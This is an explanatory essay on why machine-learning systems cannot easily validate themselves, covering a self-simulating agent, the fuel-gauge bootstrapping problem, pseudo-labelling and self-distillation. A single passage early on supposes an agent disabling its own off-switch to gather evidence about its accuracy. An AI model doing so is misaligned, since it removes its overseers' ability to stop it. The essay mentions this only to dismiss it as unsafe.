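An agent cannot infer both a person's values and their rationality from behaviour alone. Someone who eats cake while on a diet may value health and have weak willpower, or may value cake and only talk about health. The agent has to assume something about how people make mistakes before it can learn what they want, and the people it simulates will make the mistakes it assumed.

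The agent also needs a reference class, meaning a set of cases similar enough to the present one to use in calculating its success rate. In the example with the careless speakers, it used the 50 runs in which it concluded that it should wipe the disk, and its success rate was 10%. Suppose that 6 of those 50 owners had just made a backup, and that the agent was right about 4 of them. In that narrower class, its success rate is 67%. Suppose also that it considered 2,000 deletions of all sizes across the simulations and was right about 1,940. In this wider class, its success rate is 97%, and it goes ahead. The agent can calculate all three rates from the simulations, but the simulations don't determine which one it should use.

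The last difficulty is recursion. If the simulated agent also ran simulations before acting, and the agents inside those did the same, the process would never end. Turner's basic version therefore leaves the self-check out of the simulated agent, so the real agent measures the mistakes of a simpler agent than itself. Turner also suggests allowing nested checks up to some depth k, and asks whether the agent's behaviour converges as k increases.

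Adding more levels of self-simulation may not make the agent's behaviour settle. In the example with the careless speakers, an agent without a self-check wipes the disk for all 50 owners. A second agent that simulates the first finds 45 mistakes and always holds back. A third that simulates the second finds no wipes, and therefore no mistakes. If it treats an empty record as permission, it wipes the disk for all 50 owners again, and the behaviour keeps alternating as levels are added. A rule that an empty record means "ask" would stop this, but the designer has to supply it. Nested checks also take a lot of computation, because three levels with 1,000 imagined owners each require about a billion runs at the deepest level.

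### The fuel gauge that confirms itself

Philosophers have discussed a simpler version of the problem. In an example Jonathan Vogel published in 2000, a driver called Roxanne has never checked whether her fuel gauge works. Each day she sees that it reads "full", believes that the tank is full, and infers that the gauge is right. After ten days she concludes from this perfect record that the gauge is reliable, but she would have the same record if the gauge were broken.

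Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, which Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, defines as the view that a belief is justified exactly when it comes from a reliable process. Roxanne's gauge works, so on this view her beliefs about the tank are justified, although she has never tested the gauge. Her eyesight is good, so her beliefs about the readings are justified too. Each step of her reasoning looks acceptable, but she has plainly not found out whether the gauge works. Stewart Cohen called the wider difficulty the problem of easy knowledge. It affects theories that let someone gain knowledge from a source before they know the source is reliable. Kallestrup, in *Bootstrap and rollback*, discusses Vogel's and Cohen's arguments together and finds that attempts to accept such bootstrapped knowledge fail.

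*Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that banning all reasoning of this kind would go too far, and that fairly modest restrictions are enough to block the argument against reliabilism. Titelbaum's complaint about Roxanne suggests that a restriction should rule out "no-lose" investigations like hers, which could support the gauge's reliability but could never count against it.

A gauge's own readings can reveal some of its faults. If Roxanne parks with the needle at "full" and finds it at "¼" the next morning, though the tank hasn't leaked and nobody has driven the car, she knows something is wrong with the gauge. Comparing readings this way would not reveal that a gauge always reads ten litres too high. Turner's simulation has a similar limit. It can reveal faults in the agent's learning algorithm, as it did when the agent was right about only 5 of 50 owners, but no result can reveal faults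 in the model of people that produced those owners.

As with the bathroom scale, a constant error shows up only when checked against a second instrument. For Turner's agent, that would be a record of times when it was sure what real people wanted and they then told it whether it was right. Turner's essay mentions both history and simulation as sources for the outside view, and one commenter suggested that the agent consult a summary of the past instead of simulating itself. An agent could build such a record from small, reversible decisions about files and emails, but it could not safely do so by disabling its own off-switch.

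## Pseudo-labels: learning from the model's own guesses on unlabelled data

Turner's agent would invent the people on whom it tests itself. In pseudo-labelling, also called self-training, the inputs are real and the model supplies only the labels. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model on the labelled examples.
2. Have it predict a label for each unlabelled input.
3. Keep the predictions whose confidence is above a threshold, such as 95%.
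4. Retrain the model on the true labels and the kept predictions together, and repeat the process if it seems to help.

The third step is a self-assessment. Nobody checks the kept labels, so the model's own confidence determines which of its guesses count as true. If the model is well calibrated, at most 5% of the predictions above a 95% threshold will be wrong, but without labels a developer cannot tell whether it is calibrated on these inputs. (A later section covers a close relative of this method, in which developers reward a language model for agreeing with its own majority answer.)

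The model can still learn from the inputs if healthy and diseased scans form separate clusters. Even if a doctor has labelled only one scan in each cluster, the unlabelled scans show where the gap is, and the boundary between the classes probably runs through it.

### Four labels per class

Versions of the method go back to at least 1965, but some of its best-known successes came around 2020, in image recognition. In *FixMatch*, Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. For each unlabelled photograph, their program makes one copy with a slight change, such as a flip or a small shift, and another with heavy distortion. The model predicts a label for the first copy and, if its confidence is at least 95%, learns to give the second copy the same label.

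| True labels | Error, true labels only | Error, plain pseudo-labelling | Error, FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 64.5% | not tested | 11.4% |
| 250 | 41.9% | 49.8% | 5.1% |
| 4,000 | 13.6% | 16.1% | 4.3% |

Plain pseudo-labelling did worse than ignoring the unlabelled photographs, although the comparison is not quite fair because the models in the first column also trained on heavily distorted images. FixMatch did far better than either, but with so few labels its results depended on the random seed and on which images were labelled. Five runs with the same 40 labels and different seeds had error rates from 5.5% to 13.3%. With one label per class, labelling the most typical examples gave a median accuracy of 78%, while labelling a set of outliers gave 10%, the same as guessing.

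CIFAR-10 has a true label for every photograph, so Sohn and colleagues could count the wrong pseudo-labels. With the 95% threshold, the model kept 98% of its predictions by the end of training, and 3.5% of those were wrong. With a 99% threshold, it kept 92%, and 2.1% were wrong. A calibrated model would have been wrong on at most 1% of the predictions it made with at least 99% confidence, so this one was overconfident about its own training data. The method still worked because few of the pseudo-labels were wrong. When the threshold was so low that the model kept everything, 6.4% of the pseudo-labels were wrong and the test error rose from 4.8% to 6.4%.

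The distortions matter at least as much as the threshold. When the model trained on slightly changed copies instead of heavily distorted ones, its accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%. A model given nearly the same image it has just labelled can repeat its answer without learning anything, whereas a heavily distorted copy forces it to rely on features that survive the changes. The distortions also bring in knowledge from outside the model, because a person decided that a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a flip or a change of contrast, and training passes this on to the model.

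### Three hundred million unlabelled photographs

Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, used pseudo-labels where true labels were already plentiful. They trained a "teacher" model on the roughly 1.2 million labelled training photographs in ImageNet, the standard benchmark of the time, and had it label photographs from a separate collection of 300 million. They kept only photographs on which a small model's confidence was above 30%, mainly to remove pictures that belonged to none of ImageNet's classes, and took at most 130,000 per class, which left 81 million different images. A larger "student" model learned from the true labels and the teacher's labels together, then became the teacher for the next round.

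Accuracy rose to 87.6%, 88.1% and then a record 88.4% over three rounds. The same architecture trained on ImageNet alone reached 85.5%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that were especially hard for earlier models, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 83.7%. Both tests used human labels, so the evidence of improvement came from outside the model.

The student learned the teacher's full list of probabilities instead of a single label, so uncertain guesses stayed uncertain. This made the 30% threshold less risky than it seems beside FixMatch's 95%. But a student that copies the teacher exactly has nothing more to learn from those probabilities, so Xie and colleagues made the student's task harder by distorting its images and randomly switching off parts of the network. In a smaller experiment, a model with 84.0% accuracy improved to 85.1% with this noise, but only to 84.3% when they removed it from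 the unlabelled images. Adding noise to the teacher made the result worse because it lowered the quality of the labels.

### Confidence in wrong labels

Suppose a hospital's model labels 1,000 scans, and 600 of the labels pass the confidence threshold, with an average confidence of 97%. About 18 of the 600 are wrong if the model is calibrated, but 90 are wrong if its accuracy on them is 85%. The hospital can't tell which is the case from the labels and confidence scores alone.

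Retraining then teaches the model to assign a higher probability to every one of these labels, including the wrong ones. Suppose it keeps all its answers and its average confidence rises to 99%:

| | Average confidence | Errors the confidence implies | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 97% | 18 | 90 |
| After retraining | 99% | 6 | 90 |

The model's predictions now match all of its training labels, which would normally be a good sign. A radiologist who checked 50 of the 600 at random would expect to find seven or eight errors instead of one or two. A later section explains how a few true labels like these can correct an estimate.

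Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, define confirmation bias as overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels that the network predicted. They started with a simple version of the method that had no threshold and updated every CIFAR-10 image's pseudo-label after each pass through the data. With 4,000 true labels, its error rate was 11.4%, compared with 19.3% for a network trained on the true labels alone. With 500 true labels, it was 52.4%, compared with 43.6%. The baselines used a slightly different set-up, but the pseudo-labels seem to have helped when there were many true labels and done harm when there were few. The network also became much more certain of its wrong predictions during training.

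Arazo and colleagues used two remedies. The first was mixup, which discourages extreme confidence by training the network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, such as 70% cat and 30% dog. The second was to show the network true labels more often. The network trained on batches of 100 images, and with 500 true labels, only about one image per batch was labelled. They repeated the labelled images so that each batch contained at least 16. With 500 labels, mixup alone reduced the error rate from 52.4% to 32.1%, repetition alone reduced it to 35.1%, and the two together reduced it to 13.7%.

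Repeating the 500 labels stops the pseudo-labels from outweighing them, though it adds no information. Repeating them too often raised the error rate again, to 19.4% with 64 labelled images per batch. Arazo and colleagues compared these settings on 5,000 other labelled images, ten times the number of labelled images used for training. Someone with only 500 labels would find it harder to choose a good setting.

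*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also finds that confirmation bias worsens as true labels become scarcer. It reports that more accurate pseudo-labels early in training lead to a better final model, and suggests that most overfitting may happen at that stage.

### When right labels outvote wrong ones

Retraining can correct some errors and preserve others. If the hospital's 90 mislabelled scans are scattered among similar scans with correct labels, a model that must treat similar scans alike will tend to correct their labels. If they all come from one unusual scanner, the model will probably learn to label that scanner's images as healthy.

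Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They call two inputs neighbours if small changes, including the distortions used in training, could make them meet. Their main assumption is expansion. Take any small part V of class i, and let N(V) be V together with all its neighbours. The class expands by a factor c if

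P_i(N(V)) ≥ min{c × P_i(V), 1},

where P_i is the share of the class that a set contains. In other words, no small group of examples is cut off from the rest of its class. They also assume separation, meaning that small changes could give a different true label to only a small share μ of inputs.

The theorem requires that the pseudo-labels are wrong for less than a third of each class and that c is greater than 3. The student must fit the pseudo-labels while also giving neighbouring inputs the same label. Its error rate then satisfies

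student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × pseudo-label error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ.

If 15% of the pseudo-labels in each class are wrong, c is 6 and μ is negligible, the student's error is at most 0.4 × 15% = 6%. If c were 3, the multiplier would be 1, and the theorem would not guarantee any improvement.

The proof compares how many wrong pseudo-labels the student keeps with how many correct ones it must contradict to keep them. Suppose the student keeps the wrong labels on a group that makes up 5% of a class. To be consistent, it must also mislabel the group's neighbours within the class. With c = 6, the group and its neighbours make up at least 30% of the class. At most 15% of the class has wrong pseudo-labels, so the student must contradict correct labels on at least 15% to match wrong ones on 5%. It would fit the pseudo-labels better by dropping the wrong ones. The two amounts are equal when the group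 makes up 3% of the class. Wrong pseudo-labels can therefore survive on at most 3% of the class, a fifth of the original 15%. The student can make mistakes on at most another 3% elsewhere in the class, which gives the 6% in the bound.

The unusual scanner violates the expansion assumption. Its scans are neighbours only of each other, so correct labels don't outnumber the wrong ones, and requiring consistency spreads the error to any of its scans that were labelled correctly. Separation fails if the distortions change the right answer, for example if cropping a scan removes the tumour. If half of a class has the wrong label, the majority label may be wrong.

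The hospital cannot check these conditions from the model's output. It needs true labels to know how many pseudo-labels in each class are wrong, and expansion is a property of all possible scans, not only those it has collected. Wei and colleagues had the same problem with photographs, so they tested for expansion using pictures from BigGAN, an image generator. These pictures had correctly classified neighbours, which makes the assumption plausible, but the test relied on BigGAN's approximation of real photographs. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes related guarantees for simpler, linear classifiers, and these also depend on assumptions about the data.

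Naming the classes also requires true labels, however much unlabelled data the model has. Under similar assumptions, Wei and colleagues prove that a model can find the classes without any labels, but only up to a permutation. It can separate the healthy scans from the diseased ones without knowing which group is which.

### Following a gradual change

Pseudo-labels are especially tempting when the data changes after a model has been trained, because the old labels go out of date and new ones cost money. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, studied this using high-school portraits taken over many decades. A classifier trained to predict gender on portraits from 1905 to 1935 was 98% accurate on other portraits from those years, but only 75% accurate on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Retraining it on its own labels for the later portraits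 raised this to 77%. When it instead labelled portraits from the intervening years in chronological batches, and was retrained on each batch before labelling the next, it reached 84%.

*Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) writes the procedure for each period t as

h_t = the classifier f that minimises Σ ℓ(f(x), h_{t−1}(x)),

where the sum runs over the unlabelled inputs x from that period and ℓ measures disagreement. True labels enter only through the first classifier, h₀.

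Kumar and colleagues prove that this can work under certain conditions. In each period, some linear classifier must separate the classes with a clear margin. Between periods, the inputs in each class must move by less than that margin, and the proportions of the classes must stay the same. Most of the new inputs then remain on the correct side of the old boundary, so most of their pseudo-labels are right and the classifier can adjust its boundary before the next shift. The classifier makes no mistakes if the classes are perfectly separable, the starting classifier is perfect and there is unlimited unlabelled data.

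With an imperfect start, the guarantee weakens quickly. The bound on the classifier's loss (which is at least as large as its error rate) is multiplied in each period by

2/(1 − shift/margin).

If each shift is a fifth of the margin, the factor is 2.5. Even with unlimited unlabelled data, a starting loss of 1% could grow to 39% after three periods and 98% after four, because small errors in one classifier become training labels for the next. This is a worst case, and results on the portraits were much better. But Kumar and colleagues also construct data on which the loss does grow exponentially.

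A sudden change is worse. If two clusters of inputs swap places, unlabelled data from before and after look identical, so nothing in them shows that the labels should also swap. Someone who watched the clusters move could keep track of which was which. In a similar example from Kumar and colleagues, a perfect classifier gets everything wrong two periods later, and it still does after being retrained on its own labels for data from that final period.

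They also explain why retraining can raise confidence without changing any answers. A linear classifier computes a score from its weights, and the size of the score reflects its confidence. Multiplying all the weights by ten makes every prediction more confident without changing it, so the classifier fits its own labels almost perfectly. Regularization, here a limit on the size of the weights, prevents this and pushes the decision boundary away from the data. Without it, accuracy fell from 84% to 77% on the portraits and from 88% to 46% on gradually rotating handwritten digits. Adding more unlabelled data did not close the gap.

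### Malware that changes to avoid detection

Malware detectors face a harder kind of change, because malware authors deliberately alter their programs to escape detection. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) recounts the history of DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that updated itself with pseudo-labels. When later researchers tested it with a realistic proportion of harmless apps, its performance dropped suddenly and severely, which security researchers call self-poisoning. An improved version also deteriorated quickly when it had only pseudo-labels to learn from.

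ADAPT retrains a malware detector every month on its original labelled data and new pseudo-labels. It uses mixup to reduce overconfidence. It also uses separate confidence thresholds for accepting pseudo-labels of malware and harmless apps, because the detector's confidence falls more on malware as programs change. Each threshold moves towards the detector's average confidence in that class. For example, if the base threshold for malware is 90%, the average confidence is 70% and the two have equal weight, the new threshold is 80%.

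Alam and colleagues tested ADAPT with three kinds of detector on five datasets. They measured performance by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The score rose in 12 of the 15 combinations and fell by 0.1 or 0.2 points in the other three. On Drebin, the hardest dataset, ADAPT's pseudo-labels raised the best detector's score from 44.9 to 57.1, about half the gain from retraining on true labels, which raised it to 68.3. The detector missed 66% of malware without updates, 57% with ADAPT and 41% with true labels.

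These results also depended partly on outside labels. On Drebin, the researchers chose ADAPT's settings using six months of labelled apps that came after the training data. Without such labels, a company would have to guess how far to trust its detector's confidence. ADAPT is also based partly on the theory of gradual shifts, but an attacker can make a sudden one.

### Looking beyond the highest probability

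Fixed thresholds can also exclude whole classes. *When Noise Meets Long-Tail* (Guo, Huang and Li, 2026) studied models that label every pixel of an image, including sonar and underwater images. Noise lowers a model's confidence in all its labels, and that confidence is already lower for rare objects. A high threshold then rejects most rare-object labels, so the model learns little about these objects from unlabelled images and its confidence in them stays low. In controlled comparisons, noise and rarity together increased the share of rejected labels for rare classes by 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects. In one experiment, class-specific thresholds raised the share of rare-object pixels that the model labelled correctly from 62.5% to 86.4%, and a larger share of its rare-object labels were correct.

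Guo and colleagues warn that thresholds based only on a model's own predictions can reinforce confirmation bias. If a model starts labelling more pixels as bottles, its predictions alone cannot show whether it has become better at recognising bottles or is mislabelling other pixels.

*CoVar* (Liu, He and Liu, 2026) considers both a model's confidence in its top class and how it divides the remaining probability among the others. Suppose a model gives 90% to "cat" in two photographs. In the first, it gives 5% each to "dog" and "fox", and in the second it gives the other 10% to "dog". A confidence threshold treats these predictions alike, but CoVar rates the first as more reliable because the remaining probability isn't concentrated on one alternative. The penalty for such concentration increases with confidence. CoVar then uses both measures to separate reliable from unreliable predictions,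 without a hand-set threshold.

Liu and colleagues report clear gains in labelling the pixels of street scenes and everyday photographs, and competitive or better results in classifying whole images. The extra measure seems to help find uncertain predictions that a threshold would accept. But it is calculated from the same probabilities as the confidence, so it will miss errors when those probabilities show no sign of uncertainty. If the unusual scanner leads the hospital's model to give 99% to "healthy" and divide the rest evenly among the other labels, CoVar will not reject the label.

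### A calibrated model can still bias an analysis

Researchers also use pseudo-labels as data in later statistical analyses. Here a threshold can do harm even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose members of some group score 10 points higher on a test than other people, but a researcher does not know who is a member. A classifier gives half the people an 80% chance of membership and the other half a 20% chance, and both figures are accurate. The researcher labels everyone above 50% a member. Only 80% of the labelled members really belong to the group, and so do 20% of the labelled non-members, so the difference in average scores is

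10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 6 points.

The researcher underestimates the effect by 40%. Using the probabilities directly avoids this error. Scores rise by 6 points as the probability of membership rises by 0.6, which implies a 10-point difference between definite non-members and definite members.

Kurbucz (2026), in *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding*, derives a general formula for this bias in regressions that also control for other variables. The estimate shrinks towards zero by a factor

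κ = E[a_hard × a_soft] / E[a_hard²],

where E is an average, and a_hard and a_soft are the parts of the thresholded label and of the original probability that the control variables do not explain. In the example, κ is 0.6. In Kurbucz's simulations, the true effect was 1 and a 50% threshold gave an average estimate of 0.25. A stricter threshold did not help, and at 95% the formula predicts 0.15.

A researcher can calculate κ without true labels, but the formula is valid only if the classifier is calibrated at every combination of the control variables. Kurbucz recommends testing for this calibration on the labelled data first. The analysis covers only one round of pseudo-labelling, so it leaves out the effect of a model retraining on its own errors.

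On a public dataset about income, the loss from thresholding was much smaller. Kurbucz estimated how many more years of education high earners had than other people, which was 2.02 in the full data. With 2,000 labelled people, the thresholded labels recovered about 92% of this difference. The probabilities, which are better in theory, overestimated it by 1.19 years, apparently because the method also has to estimate other quantities that were hard to estimate accurately from these data. An ordinary regression on the 2,000 labelled people, without any pseudo-labels, was more accurate than either.

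## Self-distillation: retraining a model on its own outputs

Self-distillation usually reuses the original training inputs, whereas pseudo-labelling adds new ones, such as scans that no doctor has labelled. A developer trains a model, called the teacher, on labelled data, and then trains a student with the same architecture on the teacher's predictions for the same inputs. The student often does better than the teacher on new data. This is surprising, because the teacher's predictions add no information about the task beyond what was already in its training data.

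The data processing inequality limits what a model can learn from its data, but most models do not reach that limit. Real labels mix a pattern with noise, and a teacher that fits them closely learns some of both. A student trained on the teacher's outputs can beat the teacher by removing more of the noise. But self-distillation removes whatever looks like noise, which sometimes includes part of the pattern.

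### What each round removes

Kernel ridge regression, a method for fitting curves, is simple enough to show this exactly. It looks for a curve that stays close to the labels, and adds a penalty λ for roughness. Mathematically, the labels are a sum of components, from smooth trends to jagged wiggles. Each has an eigenvalue d, which is large for the components that the method treats as plausible. If a component has size z in the labels, the method gives it the size f that minimises

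(f − z)² + λf²/d.

Setting the derivative to zero gives f(1 + λ/d) = z, so

f = z × d/(d + λ).

The student repeats this calculation with f in place of z. If the penalty stays the same, each fit multiplies the component by d/(d + λ). With λ = 1, a strong component with eigenvalue 9 keeps 90% of its size per fit, and a weak one with eigenvalue 1 keeps 50%. After three fits, they keep 73% and 12.5% of their original size.

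A single fit with a larger penalty, λ = 7, also reduces the weak component to 12.5%, but it leaves only 56% of the strong one. Repeated fitting separates the two better, which helps if the weak component is noise.

Suppose the labels contain 10 units of the strong component, all of it part of the real pattern, and 6 units of the weak one. The table gives the squared error if those 6 units are pure noise and if they are real.

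| | Strong component | Weak component | Error if weak is noise | Error if weak is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 10 | 6 | 36 | 0 |
| Teacher | 9 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| First student | 8.1 | 1.5 | 5.9 | 23.9 |
| Second student | 7.3 | 0.75 | 7.9 | 34.9 |

The models' outputs are identical whether the weak component is noise or real signal, but their errors differ. If it is noise, the first student's error is just over half the teacher's, but the second student does worse than the first because the strong component is shrinking too. If it is real signal, every round of retraining increases the error.

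Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, analysed a version that resets the penalty each round so that the model's average squared distance from its current targets equals a fixed tolerance. The targets shrink each round, so the penalty must rise to keep that distance the same. Eventually the targets are so small that a flat line at zero is within the tolerance, and the solution collapses. In their example, with 11 noisy points from a sine curve, self-distillation first improved the fitted curve and then flattened it too much. The solution collapsed after four fits.

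They found a similar pattern in neural networks trained on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs. Accuracy on test photographs rose and then declined over successive rounds, while accuracy on the original training labels dropped with each round. The theory applies to such networks only approximately, but the results match its prediction that a few rounds reduce overfitting and more cause underfitting.

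### Mixing in the original labels

The student doesn't have to rely on the teacher alone. Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, studied students that learn from a mixture:

target = ξ × teacher's prediction + (1 − ξ) × original label.

The student trains on the teacher's predictions with weight ξ and on the original labels with weight 1 − ξ. At ξ = 0 it is the same as the teacher, and at ξ = 1 it trains only on the teacher's predictions. For linear regression, raising ξ from 0 to 1 provably reduces the variance caused by noisy labels but increases the bias. The best ξ rises with the amount of noise and can exceed 1, which gives the original labels a negative weight. In experiments on several classification datasets with 30% or 50% of the labels corrupted, values above 1 beat those from 0 to 1. With uncorrupted labels, setting ξ to 1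 brought no gain.

In the example above, the best ξ is about 1.2 if the weak component is noise. If the component is real, the best ξ is about −1.8, which moves the target away from the teacher's prediction and undoes most of the shrinkage. The error then falls from 10 to 0.5. *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (2026) proves that, in general, the best ξ is positive if the teacher's penalty was too small and negative if it was too large. With the best ξ, the student is strictly better than the teacher at almost any penalty. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) studies a related method for cases where the teacher's training data are unknown. It finds that mixing the teacher's and student's predictions can improve on both.

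In *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, Pareek, Du and Oh (2024) let the student use a different ξ in each round, with a fixed penalty. More rounds never hurt if these weights are optimal. Each round adds a setting that can adjust the components separately. With two components, two rounds are enough to turn the labels in the example into exactly 10 and 0, or to leave them at 10 and 6. In linear regression with d input dimensions, the gain over a single round can reach a factor of d, but only if the true pattern lies along the strongest direction in the data. On real regression datasets, the method reduced test error by up to 47%.

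This result is compatible with that of Mobahi and colleagues, whose students saw only the teacher's predictions. Pareek and colleagues reuse the original labels in every round and choose the weights by their accuracy on validation data. Those labels are needed to determine whether the final answer should be 10 and 0 or 10 and 6, since the teacher's predictions are the same in both cases.

### Averaging the labels of similar examples

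*Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise* (Jeong and Chung, 2024) describes self-distillation in classification as label averaging. Under its assumptions, the student's output for an example is roughly an average of the labels of examples with similar features. Suppose ten similar photographs all show cats, but three are labelled "dog". Averaging moves the student's output for all ten towards 70% "cat", which corrects the three wrong labels. As with pseudo-labels, this works only if correct labels outnumber wrong ones among similar examples.

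With more rounds, averaging spreads beyond each class, and the differences between classes fade too. Jeong and Chung found that when many labels are wrong, one round with a modified target can work better. The target assigns 50% to each of the teacher's two most probable classes. The student can then recover the true class even where the teacher ranked it second, as long as it is usually among the top two.

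### A language model trained on its own programs

For language models, plain self-distillation means training a model on its own unchecked answers to a set of questions. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, using one answer to each of about 10,000 programming problems. They removed empty answers and one-line stubs but did not run any of the programs.

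The researchers tested the models on 131 newer problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that runs each program against test cases. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters solved 42.4% of them on a single attempt before self-distillation and 55.3% after. On hard problems, its single-attempt success rate rose from 18.3% to 33.6%. Its chance of solving a hard problem at least once in five attempts rose even more, from 31.1% to 54.1%, so the model had not simply settled on one answer to each problem. All six models in the study improved, by 2.1 to 12.9 percentage points.

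Zhang and colleagues propose an explanation based on how they sampled the answers. They used a high temperature, which makes less likely tokens more common, but truncated the choice to the most likely tokens. They call a point in a program a lock if only one token is right there, and a fork if several approaches could work. A low temperature prevents mistakes at locks but also stops the model from exploring at forks, while a high temperature allows both. Training on the truncated samples removes the unlikely tokens at locks and leaves several options open at forks, so the model can then use a higher temperature safely.

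Changing the original model's temperature did not have this effect. Its success rate stayed between 41.3% and 43.5% at every temperature tested. In an extreme test, the training answers were sampled without truncation at such a high temperature that about 62% contained no usable code and many turned into gibberish. Training on these answers still raised the success rate to 48.1% at the best settings, so the model is very unlikely to have improved by learning from correct programs.

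The gain looks real. Zhang and colleagues searched for good settings on the same 131 problems, which could have inflated the results, but success on 374 older problems also rose, from 45.8% to 54.3%. The gain seems to be another case of sampling making a model's existing knowledge easier to use. Like the penalty in ridge regression, truncation works if an assumption holds, in this case that the unlikely tokens are mostly mistakes. That assumption may hold better for programs than for other tasks. Outside competitive programming, the 30-billion-parameter models scored about the same as before, but a smaller Qwen3 model's score on shell scripts fell from 47.5% to 31.7%.

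### Five rounds of trivia

Self-distillation can also change a model's confidence while barely affecting its accuracy. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, had a small Qwen3 model answer 3,000 trivia questions, trained it on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds. They tested it on 600 multiple-choice questions from a different source. Accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 56.7%.

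The model was badly overconfident to begin with, so its confidence was first rescaled using labelled questions. After five rounds of retraining, the same rescaling left its average confidence 4.9 points above its accuracy. Accuracy on the 20% of questions where it was most confident also fell, from 86.7% to 80.0%.

In theory, this did not have to happen. Training on an answer y changes the model's parameters in the direction that makes y more likely. If the model draws its answers exactly from its own distribution p, these changes cancel out on average:

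Σ p(y) × ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always add up to 1, so no change in the parameters can raise all of them. But Sumit and colleagues' standard procedure broke the condition in two ways. It trained on each answer twice, which pulled the model towards that answer, and it truncated the sampling. Truncation left only one token to choose from at 73% of steps, rising to 90% by the end. The entropy of the model's answers, a measure of their randomness, fell by 60% over four rounds. Entropy stayed flat when the researchers trained on each answer once and did not truncate, though they did only one run of this version.

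Rescaling the model in each round to match the average uncertainty of the calibrated starting model corrected most of the overconfidence without new labels. This worked nearly as well as rescaling with labels. The method depends on the first calibration, which used labels, and on accuracy staying about the same. If accuracy had fallen sharply, matching the old level of uncertainty would have left the model overconfident.

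In a single run, training a model on only the more confident half of its answers made overconfidence worse. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) instead has the model check its own solutions and trains it on those it accepts, and reports gains in maths, science and coding for three Qwen3 models. The check can be imperfect, but the accepted solutions have to be better than the unfiltered ones.

### Teachers with the answer in front of them

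Other methods called self-distillation use outside information. The student writes an answer, and a copy of the same model scores it token by token. The copy acts as teacher because its prompt also contains something the student lacks, such as a reference solution or the error messages from running a program. The student then learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Any improvement could come from the extra information in the teacher's prompt, so it would not show that a model can improve from its own outputs alone.

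The extra information can do harm even when it is correct. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 maths problems that were difficult for it. Without help, it scored 30%, and its answers averaged about 13,000 tokens and contained an average of 182 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". With the full solution in its prompt, it scored 98%, and its answers averaged under 2,000 tokens, with about nine such words.

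They then trained the model on 800 correct answers, all written either without help or with the solution in view. Its score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on answers written without help, and to 20.2% after training on those written with the solution in view. The second set taught the model to write as if it had the solution, and it stopped expressing doubt and correcting its work on problems where no solution was given.

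Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, re-examined a method called SDPO, whose developers had reported that it beat ordinary reinforcement learning at programming. In that method, the teacher's prompt contains a successful attempt and feedback from failed tests. The original evaluation had used the same problems for training and testing, with some of the test cases held back. Adhinarta and colleagues divided the problems into two halves, trained on one, and tested on both. They compared SDPO with GRPO, which rewards the model for programs that pass the tests. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, after 200 steps:

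| Model | SDPO, training problems | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +23.1 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +22.5 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +18.3 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

Most of the gain on the training problems remained on held-out test cases for those problems. Different tests for the same problem check the same thing, so a model that has memorised a correct program passes them all, and the overfitting showed up only on new problems. The method also made the models worse at other subjects. Training Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions raised its chemistry score from 41.3% to 77.7%, more than GRPO did, but lowered its average in four other areas by 16.6 points.

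These teachers may also make little use of the reference solution. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models with teachers that reasoned at length before answering, while the students answered directly. When the models were tested with reasoning allowed, training raised their average score on competition maths from 53.5% to 56.2%. Without the reference solution in the teacher's prompt, the score still reached 55.4%, so most of the small gain seems to come from the teacher's style of reasoning, which the model already had. When teacher and student both reasoned at length, training lowered the score to 50.7%, even with the reference solution.

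### Agreement that training creates

A student's agreement with its teacher is no evidence that either is right, because the student was trained to agree. In the ridge regression example, the distance between successive fits falls from 1.7 between the teacher and the first student to 1.1 between the two students. It falls by the same amount whether the weak component is noise or real. If it is real, the models agree more closely while their squared error rises from 10 to 34.9. After enough rounds, the models would agree perfectly because they would all predict zero.

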